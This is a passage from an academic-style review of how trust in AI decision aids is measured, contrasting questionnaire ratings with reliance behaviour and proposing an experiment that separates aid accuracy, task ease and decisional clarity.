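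The HTMT between competence and emotional trust was 0.56, well below Sun and colleagues' limit of 0.80. This supports keeping liking separate from competence. However, the emotional statements included "AI is my close friend" and one about liking to chat with it to relax, and enjoying a chat is different from liking to make decisions with a system.

Sun and colleagues also used a 12-item questionnaire on technology acceptance, which covered usability and ease of use. It correlated with overall trust at 0.57. Correcting for the acceptance questionnaire's reliability of 0.85 raises this to about 0.62, which suggests that the two differ. But the trust score combined all four groups, so competence alone might be more strongly related to ease of use. Sun and colleagues calculated the HTMT only between their own four groups and left ease of use out of the factor analysis. They also asked about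 generative AI in general, not about a task people had just finished, so they did not test task ease or decisional clarity.

### Trust and ease in the same experiment

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured trust, workload, usefulness and ease of use in one experiment. They asked 162 people to check 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full articles, another had three relevant passages for each answer, and the third had another AI's explanation of whether each answer was right.

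| Average rating | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Trust in the supporting information (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Workload (0 to 20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Ease of use of the supporting information (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Usefulness of the supporting information (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Confidence in own judgement (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

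People given passages instead of full articles reported less work (p = 0.002) and found the information easier to use (p = 0.003), but they did not trust the AI's answers significantly more (p = 0.46). People given explanations instead of passages trusted the answers much more (p < 0.001), but reported about the same workload (p = 0.66) and ease of use (p = 0.97). This pattern would be very unlikely if the questionnaires all measured one general feeling about the system.

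The experiment with uninhabited vehicles showed that making a task easier does not necessarily raise trust. Irons and colleagues add that trust can rise without users reporting that the work is easier. Participants heard that a different AI would check each answer, so its explanations may have seemed like a second opinion. But the researchers had instructed that AI to justify the answer, even when the answer was wrong.

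The separation was not perfect. People with explanations made correct judgements faster than those with passages (25.4 against 33.0 seconds), so their work may have been easier in a way the workload questions did not measure. The separation was also imperfect for usefulness, which was higher with explanations than with full articles, while passages did not differ significantly from either.

The ease and trust questions were also about different things, the first about using the supporting information and the second about the AI that had produced the answers. Trust in the supporting information, which is fairer to compare with ease of use, barely changed while ease rose. That may be partly because one group rated the original articles, which people have good reason to trust even when they are tedious to search.

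Irons and colleagues compared group averages and did not report a factor analysis of the ratings or a correlation between trust and ease. The averages show that trust and ease scores can respond to different changes, but an easy session may still have influenced individual users' trust. They also did not measure decisional clarity. The nearest measure was participants' confidence in their judgements, which did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.60), even though one group reported higher trust.

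### Are trust and workload scientific constructs?

Some researchers doubt that terms like these explain anything. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Dekker and Hollnagel criticised the use of everyday psychological terms to explain how people work with machines. Their main example was complacency. An investigator who says that a pilot failed to check an instrument because of complacency may only have renamed the failure. They argued that such explanations replace one broad label with another, are hard to prove wrong, and are easy to extend to situations where nobody has tested them. They wanted researchers to break these concepts down into more specific ones tied to observable behaviour.

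Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 by defending the concepts of trust, mental workload and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening around them. They cited many experiments using behaviour, physiological signals and ratings, and argued that these concepts lead to predictions that can be proved wrong. They also argued that workload is different from performance. Two operators may do equally well on a task, but if one is already close to her limit, she will struggle more when a second task arrives, which could not be predicted from their performance on the first task alone.

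The criticism has merit when a trust questionnaire includes questions about the behaviour it is supposed to explain. One statement in Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire is that the user trusts the system's judgement over her own when she is unsure what to decide. If a pharmacist agrees with this and then follows the aid whenever she is unsure, saying that she did so because she trusts it adds very little. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* has a milder version of the problem. Statistical models that included the full trust score accounted for more than 70% of the variation in people's intention to use a system. But one of the statements used to measure intention was "I would follow the system's recommendation", and someone who had just said that she can trust the system would find it odd to disagree.

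The results from Irons and colleagues support the defence, at least for trust and workload. The two ratings responded to different changes, although the experiment could easily have shown them moving together. None of these studies has tested decisional clarity in a similar way, by making a choice feel clearer without also making it easier or changing the aid's reliability. Until a study does, an evaluator who explains a high trust score by saying that users found their choices clear is open to Dekker and Hollnagel's objection.

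## Does behaviour reveal trust better than ratings do?

Dekker and Hollnagel asked for observable behaviour, and for a decision aid the obvious candidate is whether users follow its advice. A hospital can count accepted recommendations without a questionnaire, so the result doesn't depend on how a pharmacist interprets "trust" or on her mood when she answers. Some researchers call such counts "behavioural trust", but people also follow advice for reasons other than trust. The simplest count also includes recommendations that match what the user would have decided without the aid.

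### Three measures of reliance

Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of AI Reliance*, describe three common measures:

agreement rate = cases where the final answer matches the advice ÷ all cases with advice

switch rate = cases where the user changes to the aid's answer ÷ cases where her first answer differed from it

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

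An evaluator can calculate the agreement rate from ordinary records because it requires only the user's final answer. Treating it as reliance assumes that users agree because of the advice. The switch rate avoids that assumption, but users have to answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards. It assumes that they would have kept their first answer without the advice. A pharmacist who was guessing might have changed her answer on a second look anyway, and when there are only two options, any change after a disagreement counts as a switch to the aid's answer.

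Weight of advice is used for numerical answers. If the pharmacist would give 40 mg, the aid recommends 60 mg and she settles on 50 mg, the weight is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. The formula fails when her first estimate equals the advice, because it divides by zero, and it gives erratic results when the two are close. If she starts at 58 mg and ends at 61 mg, her weight of advice is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5, although she has barely changed the dose.

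### How difficulty distorts agreement

In the running example, a pharmacist who never looked at the aid would still agree with it on 86% of easy cases and 58% of hard ones. An evaluator who compared an easy day with a hard one might wrongly conclude that she relied on the aid much more on the easy day.

The table compares her with two other users. One switches to the aid's answer in half of all disagreements, whether the case is easy or hard. The other chooses whichever answer is more likely to be right for that kind of case, so she keeps her own on easy cases and switches to the aid's on hard ones.

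| | Agreement, easy | Agreement, hard | Switch rate, easy | Switch rate, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 86% | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| Switches half the time | 93% | 79% | 50% | 50% |
| Sides with the more accurate party | 86% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Easy cases raise agreement for the first two users and lower it for the third. The hospital therefore could not tell from a change in the agreement rate between January and June whether pharmacists relied on the aid more or less than before.

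A comparison in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* reversed for a related reason. When the AI's advice was correct, people who saw it immediately agreed with it more often than people who made their own decision first. But 89% of those first decisions already matched the correct advice. Once the researchers accounted for these matches, the people who had decided first agreed more often.

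### Switching and self-confidence

The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changes to the aid's answer. It is therefore zero on both easy and hard cases for a user who ignores the aid. For a user who sides with whichever is more accurate, herself or the aid, it rises from 0% on easy cases to 100% on hard ones, although she trusts the aid equally on both. When they disagree, the aid is more likely to be right if its accuracy, q, is greater than hers, p, so she has to compare her trust in the aid with her confidence in herself.

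In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, who could control it by hand or leave parts of it to automatic controllers. They rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control, and Lee found that they seemed to compare the two when choosing how to run the plant. In a 1994 paper with the same title, Lee and Neville Moray concluded that operators generally used the automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when it did not.

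A statistical model combining trust, self-confidence and individual biases explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. These figures cover all the factors together, so they don't show how much trust contributed by itself. Lee also found that operators checked automation more often when they distrusted it. Checking may therefore be a useful sign of distrust, and an evaluator who records only final choices would miss it.

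In the hospital example, trust ratings rose in June, but pharmacists could have switched to the aid's answer less often that month because they felt surer of themselves on easy prescriptions. The two measures would then move in opposite directions even if nobody had changed their mind about the aid's reliability. To reduce this problem, the hospital could ask pharmacists how confident they are in each first answer and compare switch rates only between answers given with similar confidence.

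Asking people to answer before they see advice can change how they respond to it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found that people accepted wrong advice more often when they had to answer first (p = 0.001), although earlier research had suggested that answering first would make them more careful. This matters because 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for a first answer in at least part of the experiment, whereas many real aids show their advice immediately.

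Disagreements can also be scarce. On 100 easy prescriptions in the running example, the pharmacist and the aid disagree about 14 times. Researchers can get more observations by making the AI disagree on purpose. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, the AI always recommended the option the participant had not chosen, so its advice was right exactly when the participant's first answer was wrong. The researchers acknowledge that this design cannot test whether people respond to an AI's accuracy separately from their own knowledge.

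### Telling good advice from bad

Two pharmacists may accept the same number of recommendations for different reasons. One may recognise good advice when she sees it, while the other accepts nearly everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the ability to tell good advice from bad from a general tendency to accept it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to AI advice as follows:

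1. Divide the recommendations into right and wrong ones.
2. Calculate the hit rate, which is the share of right recommendations the user accepted, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of wrong ones she accepted.
3. Convert each rate to a z-score, its position on a standard normal curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, and a rate of 84% becomes about 1.
4. Calculate sensitivity and the criterion:

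sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Higher sensitivity means the user's choices better distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones. A negative criterion means the user leans towards accepting advice, and a positive one means leaning towards rejecting it. The method assumes that the evidence varies equally widely for right and wrong recommendations.

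Here are the results for two of the users in the running example, counting a final answer that matches the advice as acceptance.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid, easy cases | 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 0 |
| Ignores the aid, hard cases | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Switches half the time, easy cases | 97.5% | 52.5% | 1.90 | −1.01 |
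| Switches half the time, hard cases | 80% | 70% | 0.32 | −0.68 |

Unlike the agreement rate, the criterion correctly shows that the first user has no tendency to accept advice, whatever the difficulty. Her high sensitivity on easy cases reflects her own knowledge, because she never looked at the advice. But difficulty still has some effect on the criterion. The second user switches in half of her disagreements on both easy and hard cases, yet by this measure she appears more inclined to accept advice on the easy ones. An evaluator should therefore compare criteria between sessions of similar difficulty.

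Good aids make few mistakes, so the false alarm rate often depends on very few cases. If the aid was wrong twice and the user rejected both recommendations, her false alarm rate is 0%, and the z-score is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of wrong recommendations. The false alarm rate then becomes 0.5 ÷ 3 = 17%. This large change shows that two cases are too few for a reliable estimate. *Interacting with fallible AI*, the report on the Paderborn experiments, used a Bayesian version of the analysis that accounts for this uncertainty.

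A lenient criterion for accepting an aid's recommendations isn't always a mistake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes. Suppose the aid is right 90% of the time. If accepting a wrong recommendation is as harmful as rejecting a right one, the user should lean strongly towards accepting. If it is nine times as harmful, that offsets the nine-to-one odds that the aid is right, and she should lean neither way. A pharmacist who becomes stricter when handling a dangerous drug may still think the aid is exactly as reliable as before.

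Separating the two can also reveal effects that don't show up in accuracy. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared an aid that recommended answers with one designed around people's own hypotheses. The 290 participants performed equally well with either aid, but those who received recommendations acted on weaker evidence.

### Where users lose accuracy

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separately measure how much accuracy people lose by following advice too often or too rarely and by following it in the wrong cases. They argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance confuses the two. If people using an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet many of their errors may come from accepting its wrong answers, which researchers would normally call relying on it too much.

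Their method compares the user with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the user's first answer and the aid's answer, and must choose between the two answers.

1. Find the baseline, which is the accuracy of either always following the aid or always following the user, whichever is higher.
2. Find the benchmark, which is the accuracy of the ideal decision-maker, who makes the best choice in each case.
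3. Count how often the real user follows the aid when the two disagree. This is her reliance level.
4. Find the best accuracy the ideal decision-maker could achieve with the same reliance level.
5. Subtract the result of step 4 from the benchmark to get the reliance loss. Subtract the user's actual accuracy from the result of step 4 to get the discrimination loss.

Guo and colleagues then divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, so that they can compare different tasks.

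Suppose half of the cases in the running example are easy and half are hard, and the ideal decision-maker can tell which is which but knows nothing else about them. Always following the aid gives the baseline of 90%. She reaches the benchmark of 92.5% by following the user on easy cases and the aid on hard ones. Three-quarters of disagreements occur on hard cases, so she follows the aid in 75% of disagreements.

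| | Follows the aid in disagreements | Final accuracy | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal decision-maker | 75% | 92.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows the aid | 100% | 90.0% | 2.5 points | 0 |
| Follows it in a random 75% | 75% | 86.9% | 0 | 5.6 points |

The last user follows the aid exactly as often as she should, but does worse than the user who accepts all of its advice. Neither raising nor lowering her trust would bring her to the benchmark. She needs help recognising which cases she can handle better than the aid.

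Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from an American law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that the AI's explanations made people rely on it too much. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly, much less than following it on the wrong questions did.

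This analysis needs the answers users reach on their own as well as their final answers. It can also overstate what people could have achieved, because the ideal decision-maker may use patterns that appear in the data only by chance. Guo and colleagues repeated their calculations with a more cautious estimate and reached the same conclusions.

### Inferring reliance without a first answer

If an aid shows its advice immediately, an evaluator can estimate what users would have answered alone by giving the same cases to people without the aid. *Beyond AI advice* calculates the change the advice produced as a fraction of the largest change it could have produced. Suppose 60% of unaided pharmacists get a case right, compared with 80% of those who see a correct recommendation. The advice raised accuracy by 20 of a possible 40 percentage points, so people accepted it about half the time when they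 would otherwise have been wrong.

A cognitive model can make a similar estimate for individual users. Each person works on some cases with the aid and some without it. The model uses the unaided cases to estimate each person's skill, each case's difficulty and how confident the person would have felt without the aid. It then estimates the chance that the person would switch to the aid's answer after a disagreement. That chance can vary with the person's confidence and the confidence the aid displays.

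The basic equation for a case where the aid is right is

chance of a right final answer = p + (1 − p) × s,

where p is the chance that the user would have been right alone and s is the chance that she switches when she would have been wrong. If p is 0.60 and she gives the right answer 80% of the time with the aid, s must be 0.50. The equation assumes that users never abandon an answer that matches the advice.

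Researchers tested such a model on people who classified blurred and distorted photographs with an AI's help. The model's estimates of switching were similar to the switching observed in another group, who answered before seeing the advice. Both groups followed the AI more when they were unsure and the AI was confident. The agreement rate alone could not have separated these influences from matches that would have occurred without the advice.

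The model makes comparisons fairer because it can estimate whether a user would follow one aid more than another when the cases are equally difficult and she is equally unsure of her own judgement. Any remaining difference would be better evidence about trust than raw agreement, but it could have other causes, such as one aid taking more effort to check.

### How closely do ratings match behaviour?

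Spillner and colleagues compared trust ratings with agreement and switching. The 298 people who finished their online experiment judged whether each of 15 university students was likely to graduate or drop out. An AI predicted each student's outcome and was right about 11 of them. Participants never learned which answers were correct. At the end, they completed a shortened version of Madsen and Gregor's trust questionnaire, without its sections on understanding and liking the system.

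| | Correlation with rated trust | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Switch rate | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.39 |

Rated trust therefore shared only about 6% of its variation with either kind of behaviour. The switch rate came from the 146 people who had answered before seeing the advice. Each of them probably disagreed with the AI only about six times, so individual switch rates are imprecise, which weakens their correlation with rated trust. A rough correction for this and for error in the questionnaire raises the correlation to about 0.35, which is still far too low to treat the two measures as interchangeable.

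People who felt they knew more about the subject reported more trust in the AI, but did not rely on it detectably more or less. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who found the students' data easier to assess may have trusted the AI more because it confirmed their own reasoning. If so, ease raised the trust rating without changing behaviour. The experiment did not measure how easy people found the task, so this explanation is untested.

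In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) found no detectable link between 17 US Army aviators' trust in automation and their use of it. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators handled four tasks at once on a flight simulator. They could hand any task to the automation, on their own initiative or when prompted. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. The aviators completed Jian's trust questionnaire after each trial.

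Neither reliability nor the order of easy and hard periods significantly affected how much the aviators used the automation. Trust did not predict how long they left it on, how often they chose it themselves (p = 0.99) or how often they followed a prompt (p = 0.39). The task affected their choices much more. On their own initiative, they handed over resource management in 59 of 68 trials, but communications in only 25. They were more likely to follow a prompt when they reported a higher workload (p < 0.001).

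These results fit the idea that people use automation to cope with demanding work whether or not they trust it more. They resemble the trip-planning experiment, in which a harder task increased reliance without changing trust. But Ranes and colleagues tested only 17 aviators, so they could easily have missed a moderate link. Five minutes may also have been too short for the aviators to notice the difference in reliability. Every trial contained both easy and hard periods, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of difficulty. The automation took over whole tasks, whereas a decision aid leaves the choice to the user.

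Trust in different advisers can also vary greatly while behaviour stays much the same. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with an AI chatbot, some with another participant, and a third group received no advice. The experiment had 572 participants, including those who gave advice.

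| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the adviser (1 to 7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| Average donation suggested, if any | £36.70 | £35.90 | – |
| Average donation made | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Average confidence in the decision | 82.7 | 83.4 | 78.7 |

The difference in trustworthiness was large (d = 0.92), but neither donations nor confidence differed significantly between the groups. As Maier and colleagues point out, the AI and human advisers suggested almost the same amounts. Even if people had followed the AI much more closely, they would have had little reason to donate a different amount. The results therefore don't show that trust had no effect on whether people followed advice. A stronger test would give both kinds of adviser the same range of suggestions, from low to high, and compare how far each moved people from their first choice.

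### Relying on advice without trusting it

Behaviour shows whether people use advice, but a pharmacist with forty people in the queue may use it without trusting it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, argue that perceived risk, self-confidence and time pressure can make reliance differ from trust. Eckhardt and colleagues give the example of a judge who distrusts software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. The judge may still base a sentence on its prediction, for lack of an alternative or to pass on some of the responsibility.

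Convenience can also lead people to use an aid they don't trust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science about explanations of electrical engineering from people and from AI. The students trusted teaching assistants more but said they often avoided asking them for fear of seeming incompetent. They doubted the AI's accuracy but used it because it was private and always available. One student called it "terrible at math" but said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." The study relied on a small group's own accounts, and the researchers did not observe how the students normally worked.

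If the hospital counted only how often its pharmacists accepted recommendations, it would make the opposite mistake and underestimate the trust of a pharmacist who trusts the aid but is an expert on heart drugs. She might override the aid on most of the heart prescriptions where they disagree, because she has good reason to trust herself more. Her switch rate would be low, even though she might correctly say, if asked, that the aid is right nine times in ten.

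## What experiment would separate trust, ease and clarity?

None of the experiments described so far independently varied an aid's accuracy, the difficulty of its cases and the clarity of its advice. The design proposed below would do so. It combines parts of published studies but has not itself been tested.

Participants review 30 cases with an aid's help. Each case has two options, such as confirming or rejecting a prescription, and one of them is correct. The researchers assign people at random to eight groups, which cover every combination of:

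- an aid that is right in 70% or 90% of cases (21 or 27 of the 30)
- hard cases or easy ones, which people without the aid get right about 60% or 95% of the time
- advice that makes a single recommendation or weighs two options against each other.

Each participant sees one aid, one level of difficulty and one style of advice. People rate each aid's overall reliability only once, so if they saw both easy and hard cases, the rating would not show how much came from each. With 45 people in each of the eight groups, or 360 in all, each main comparison is between two sets of 180 people. That gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in a rating that people give once.

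This arrangement could miss an effect that appears only when ease changes, and Schwarz's review suggests that ease has more influence when it changes. The researchers could therefore add a second block of 30 cases at the other level of difficulty, with a differently named aid. Half of the participants would go from easy to hard and half from hard to easy. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) similarly used two difficulty orders. Beliefs about one aid can carry over to the next, so the main analysis should use only the first block.

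### Choosing the cases

The researchers need a pretest to find out which cases people like their participants find easy. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 90 students answer 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and rate their confidence in each answer. The share of students who answered correctly ranged from 19% to 88%, depending on the question.

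If only 19% of people get a question right when guessing would produce about 50%, something about it attracts people to the wrong answer, and it may well feel easy. Pretest participants should therefore also rate how easy each case felt. The researchers can then keep cases that nearly everyone gets right and finds easy, and cases that about 60% get right and most people find hard.

Researchers can also use unaided accuracy to check the result. In Ha and colleagues' epidemic study, participants without AI help tagged a median of 70 posts on the easy task and 50 on the hard one. However, the AI learned from the posts each participant tagged, and it was less accurate on the hard task.

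To avoid that problem, the researchers should write all the advice in advance and make the aid wrong equally often on easy and hard cases. They should not average other people's answers, as *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) did with the responses of about 50 people. That method suited a study in which everyone received identical advice under different labels, but here it would probably produce worse advice on the hard cases, because people get those wrong more often.

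Every case needs both a correct and an incorrect piece of advice, so that the aid can be right about it for some participants and wrong for others. The incorrect advice should look like the correct advice. *To Believe or Not To Believe* used plausible wrong answers that an AI generated and the researchers edited to match the right ones in format and level of detail.

Easy and hard cases will still differ in one way, because people spot an aid's errors more readily on easy cases and such errors seem to reduce their trust in it more. The experiment would therefore measure the combined effect of giving people easier cases, which may be smaller than the effect of the feeling of ease alone.

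### Making the advice more or less clear

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed decision aids that present evidence for and against each option and don't necessarily recommend one. The experiment needs a milder version, because an aid that reaches no conclusion has no accuracy to compare. Both styles should contain the same facts and favour the same option equally strongly:

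| Single recommendation | Weighed options |
|---|---|
| Confirm. The drug suits the infection and the dose is standard. It may interact mildly with her blood pressure tablets, but the reasons to confirm are stronger. | To confirm: the drug suits the infection and the dose is standard. To reject: it may interact mildly with her blood pressure tablets. The reasons to confirm are stronger. |

Changing the style may also change how much work people do. Benk and Miller asked participants whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those given only a recommendation. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) found that people made more accurate decisions with evidence for competing options than with a recommendation and an explanation.

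A pilot study should therefore check that the two styles of advice differ in how clear people find their choices, but hardly at all in how easy they find the cases. If ease changes too, the researchers can still report how the style affects trust, but they can't attribute the effect to clarity.

### What to ask

| What it measures | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Task ease | How easy or difficult was this case for you? | 1 (very difficult) to 7 (very easy) |
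| Decisional clarity: what to choose | How clear was it to you which option to choose? | 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely) |
| Decisional clarity: why | How clear were your reasons for choosing it? | 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely) |
| Decision confidence | What is the chance that your decision is correct? | 50% to 100% |
| In-task trust | How much did you trust the aid's advice on this case? | 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely) |
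| Overall reliability | Out of 100 new cases like these, how many would the aid get right? | 0 to 100 |

Clarity needs two questions because the style of advice could affect the answers differently. Advice that weighs the options might leave a pharmacist less sure what to choose but better able to explain her choice.

The confidence scale starts at 50% because a guess between two options has an even chance of being right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used a scale on which 0 meant "purely guessing" and 100 meant "totally certain". That scale measures how sure people feel, but an answer of 60 on it doesn't mean a 60% chance of being correct.

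The last two questions separate people's judgement of one piece of advice from their judgement of the aid. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) made a similar distinction by asking people whether the AI's estimate was accurate "in this round", whether its estimates were accurate overall, and whether they trusted its estimates overall. Without the words "like these" in the last question, two people might give different answers because one imagined routine prescriptions and the other rare ones.

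All participants would answer the reliability question once, after the 30th case, because people's estimates of a system's accuracy can change during a session even when its accuracy doesn't. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) asked people to estimate a system's accuracy as a percentage after each of three rounds of 30 images, and told them not to count its errors. The rounds were long enough for people to form an informed impression without simply remembering the exact score. The system was right 80% of the time in every round, but people's estimates fell between the first and the third. When the researchers used text instead of images, people thought the system had improved.

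### Order, feedback and the burden of asking

For each case, participants see the advice, make their decision, answer the questions and then learn the correct answer. If they learned it before rating their trust, they might simply report whether the advice had been right.

Asking about ease just before trust could remind people that the case was easy and lead them to discount that feeling when they answer about trust. Asking about trust first could affect their answers about ease. The researchers should randomize the order across participants and check whether it changes the results.

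Five questions after each of 30 cases would mean 150 answers. Benk and Miller's participants took a median of 35 minutes over 20 decisions, so giving that many answers could easily become tiring. Instead, participants could rate their trust after every case and answer one of the other four questions, chosen at random, which would cut the total to 60 answers. An additional group could answer nothing until the end, to show whether frequent questions change the final ratings.

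Jones and colleagues' results support giving participants feedback, because trust can't follow an aid's accuracy if participants can't tell how accurate it is. Their students discussed five questions with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the AI was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. Without feedback, students in the three groups adopted its answer to the fifth question about equally often (90%, 88% and 89%). They also gave the same average rating for how often it had been wrong (4.0 out of 7) whether it had been wrong half the time or every time. With feedback, these ratings were 4.6 and 5.6.

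Feedback also gives people less reason to consult their feelings, as in the experiment with uninhabited vehicles, and many real aids provide none. A second experiment should therefore repeat the first without it. If participants then judged the aid by how often it agreed with their own view, their estimates would look like this:

| | Hard cases | Easy cases |
|---|---|---|
| Aid is right 70% of the time | 54 | 68 |
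| Aid is right 90% of the time | 58 | 86 |

These figures come from the agreement formula and assume that the user's and the aid's errors are independent. On average, easier cases would raise the estimates by 21 points, and a more accurate aid by only 11. In that experiment, a large effect of ease on estimated accuracy would not show that people had misread a feeling, because people who only counted how often they agreed with the aid would show the same effect.

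### A model of the ratings

The researchers can analyse the trust ratings with a mixed model, which estimates the effects of the experimental changes while allowing for differences between people and between cases:

Tᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁Aᵢ + β₂Eᵢ + β₃Cᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here Tᵢⱼ is the trust that person i reports on case j. A, E and C stand for the aid's accuracy, the ease of the cases and the clarity of the advice. Each is +½ in the high condition and −½ in the low one, so β₁ is the difference in trust between the 90% and 70% aids, β₂ the difference between easy and hard cases, and β₃ the difference between the two styles of advice.

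The random effect uᵢ allows for people who give high or low ratings in general, and the random effect vⱼ allows for cases that attract more or less trust than others of the same difficulty. The remaining variation goes into eᵢⱼ. Adding the product of A and E would test whether accuracy matters more on hard cases than on easy ones. Each person gives only one overall reliability estimate, so those estimates need only an ordinary regression on A, E and C.

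Leaving the differences between cases out of the analysis would make the effect of ease look far more certain than it is. In a similar model in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), differences between participants accounted for about 7% of the variation that the experimental factors left unexplained, and differences between statements for about 6%. If trust ratings varied in the same proportions, the choice of cases would contribute about four-fifths of the sampling variance in the comparison between 30 easy cases and 30 hard ones. Recruiting more people would do little to reduce that variance, because an unusual case affects everyone who sees it.

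Doubling the number of participants would shrink the standard error for ease by about 5%, while doubling the pool of cases, with each person still seeing 30, would shrink it by about 22%. The other two comparisons depend less on which cases are chosen, because the same cases appear with both aids and both styles of advice.

### Why not just ask about ease and adjust for it?

A simpler study would give everyone the same mixture of cases, ask about trust and ease, and use a regression to "control for" ease. But trust may itself make the work easier, because people who trust an aid may check it less.

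Suppose ease has no effect on trust. A more accurate aid raises trust by 0.4 points, and each extra point of trust makes the work feel half a point easier. Suppose also that, among people using the same aid, both ratings have a standard deviation of one point. A regression of trust on accuracy and rated ease would then wrongly show each extra point of ease raising trust by 0.5 points. The estimated effect of accuracy would fall from 0.4 to 0.3, because part of the trust that accuracy produced would be counted as an effect of ease.

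When researchers assign easy or hard cases at random, a participant's trust can't influence which cases she receives. The ease ratings are still useful for checking that the easy cases felt easier, but the main analysis should compare the groups without using those ratings.

### An invented set of results

Suppose the experiment with feedback produces these averages, combining the two styles of advice:

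| Cases | Aid's accuracy | In-task trust (1 to 7) | Estimated correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 70% | 3.8 | 68 |
| Hard | 90% | 4.2 | 84 |
| Easy | 70% | 4.9 | 70 |
| Easy | 90% | 5.3 | 86 |

The more accurate aid raises trust by 0.4 points on both hard and easy cases. Easier cases raise trust by 1.1 points with either aid. The estimates, by contrast, rise by 16 points with the more accurate aid and by only 2 with easier cases.

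| | Effect of a more accurate aid | Effect of easier cases |
|---|---|---|
| In-task trust | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| Estimated correct answers | +16 | +2 |

Participants could evidently tell the better aid from the worse one, since their accuracy estimates reflected most of the real 20-point difference. But their trust ratings were a poor guide to how accurate they believed each aid was. The 70% aid on easy cases was rated higher for trust than the 90% aid on hard cases (4.9 against 4.2), although its users expected 14 fewer correct answers.

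These results would not show that anyone had made a mistake. A participant might report more trust on an easy case because she could check the advice herself, or because less seemed to be at risk. Frequent agreement with the aid could also raise the average rating if people use the seven-point scale unevenly, so that low ratings after disagreements don't fully offset high ratings after agreements. The researchers should therefore also look at ratings after agreements and disagreements separately. To do this, they would need to estimate what participants would have answered alone, which the pretest can supply only as an average for each case.

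The 2-point difference also would not prove that ease had no effect on the estimates. If estimates within each group had a standard deviation of 15, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −1 to 5 points, which would rule out a large effect but not a small one. Before collecting data, the researchers should decide how small a difference they would treat as negligible and register that decision along with their hypotheses, as Jones and colleagues did with their hypotheses and analysis plans.

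If ease raised both trust and the accuracy estimates, people would seem to think the aid is more accurate on easy cases. They might be misreading the feeling of ease as a sign of accuracy, but they could also just expect machines to do better on easy tasks. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), one participant explained, "I trust the robot because this seems like a simple enough task." If the aid's accuracy affected neither trust nor the estimates, participants probably hadn't noticed the difference between the aids, and the experiment would provide little evidence about whether trust follows perceived reliability.

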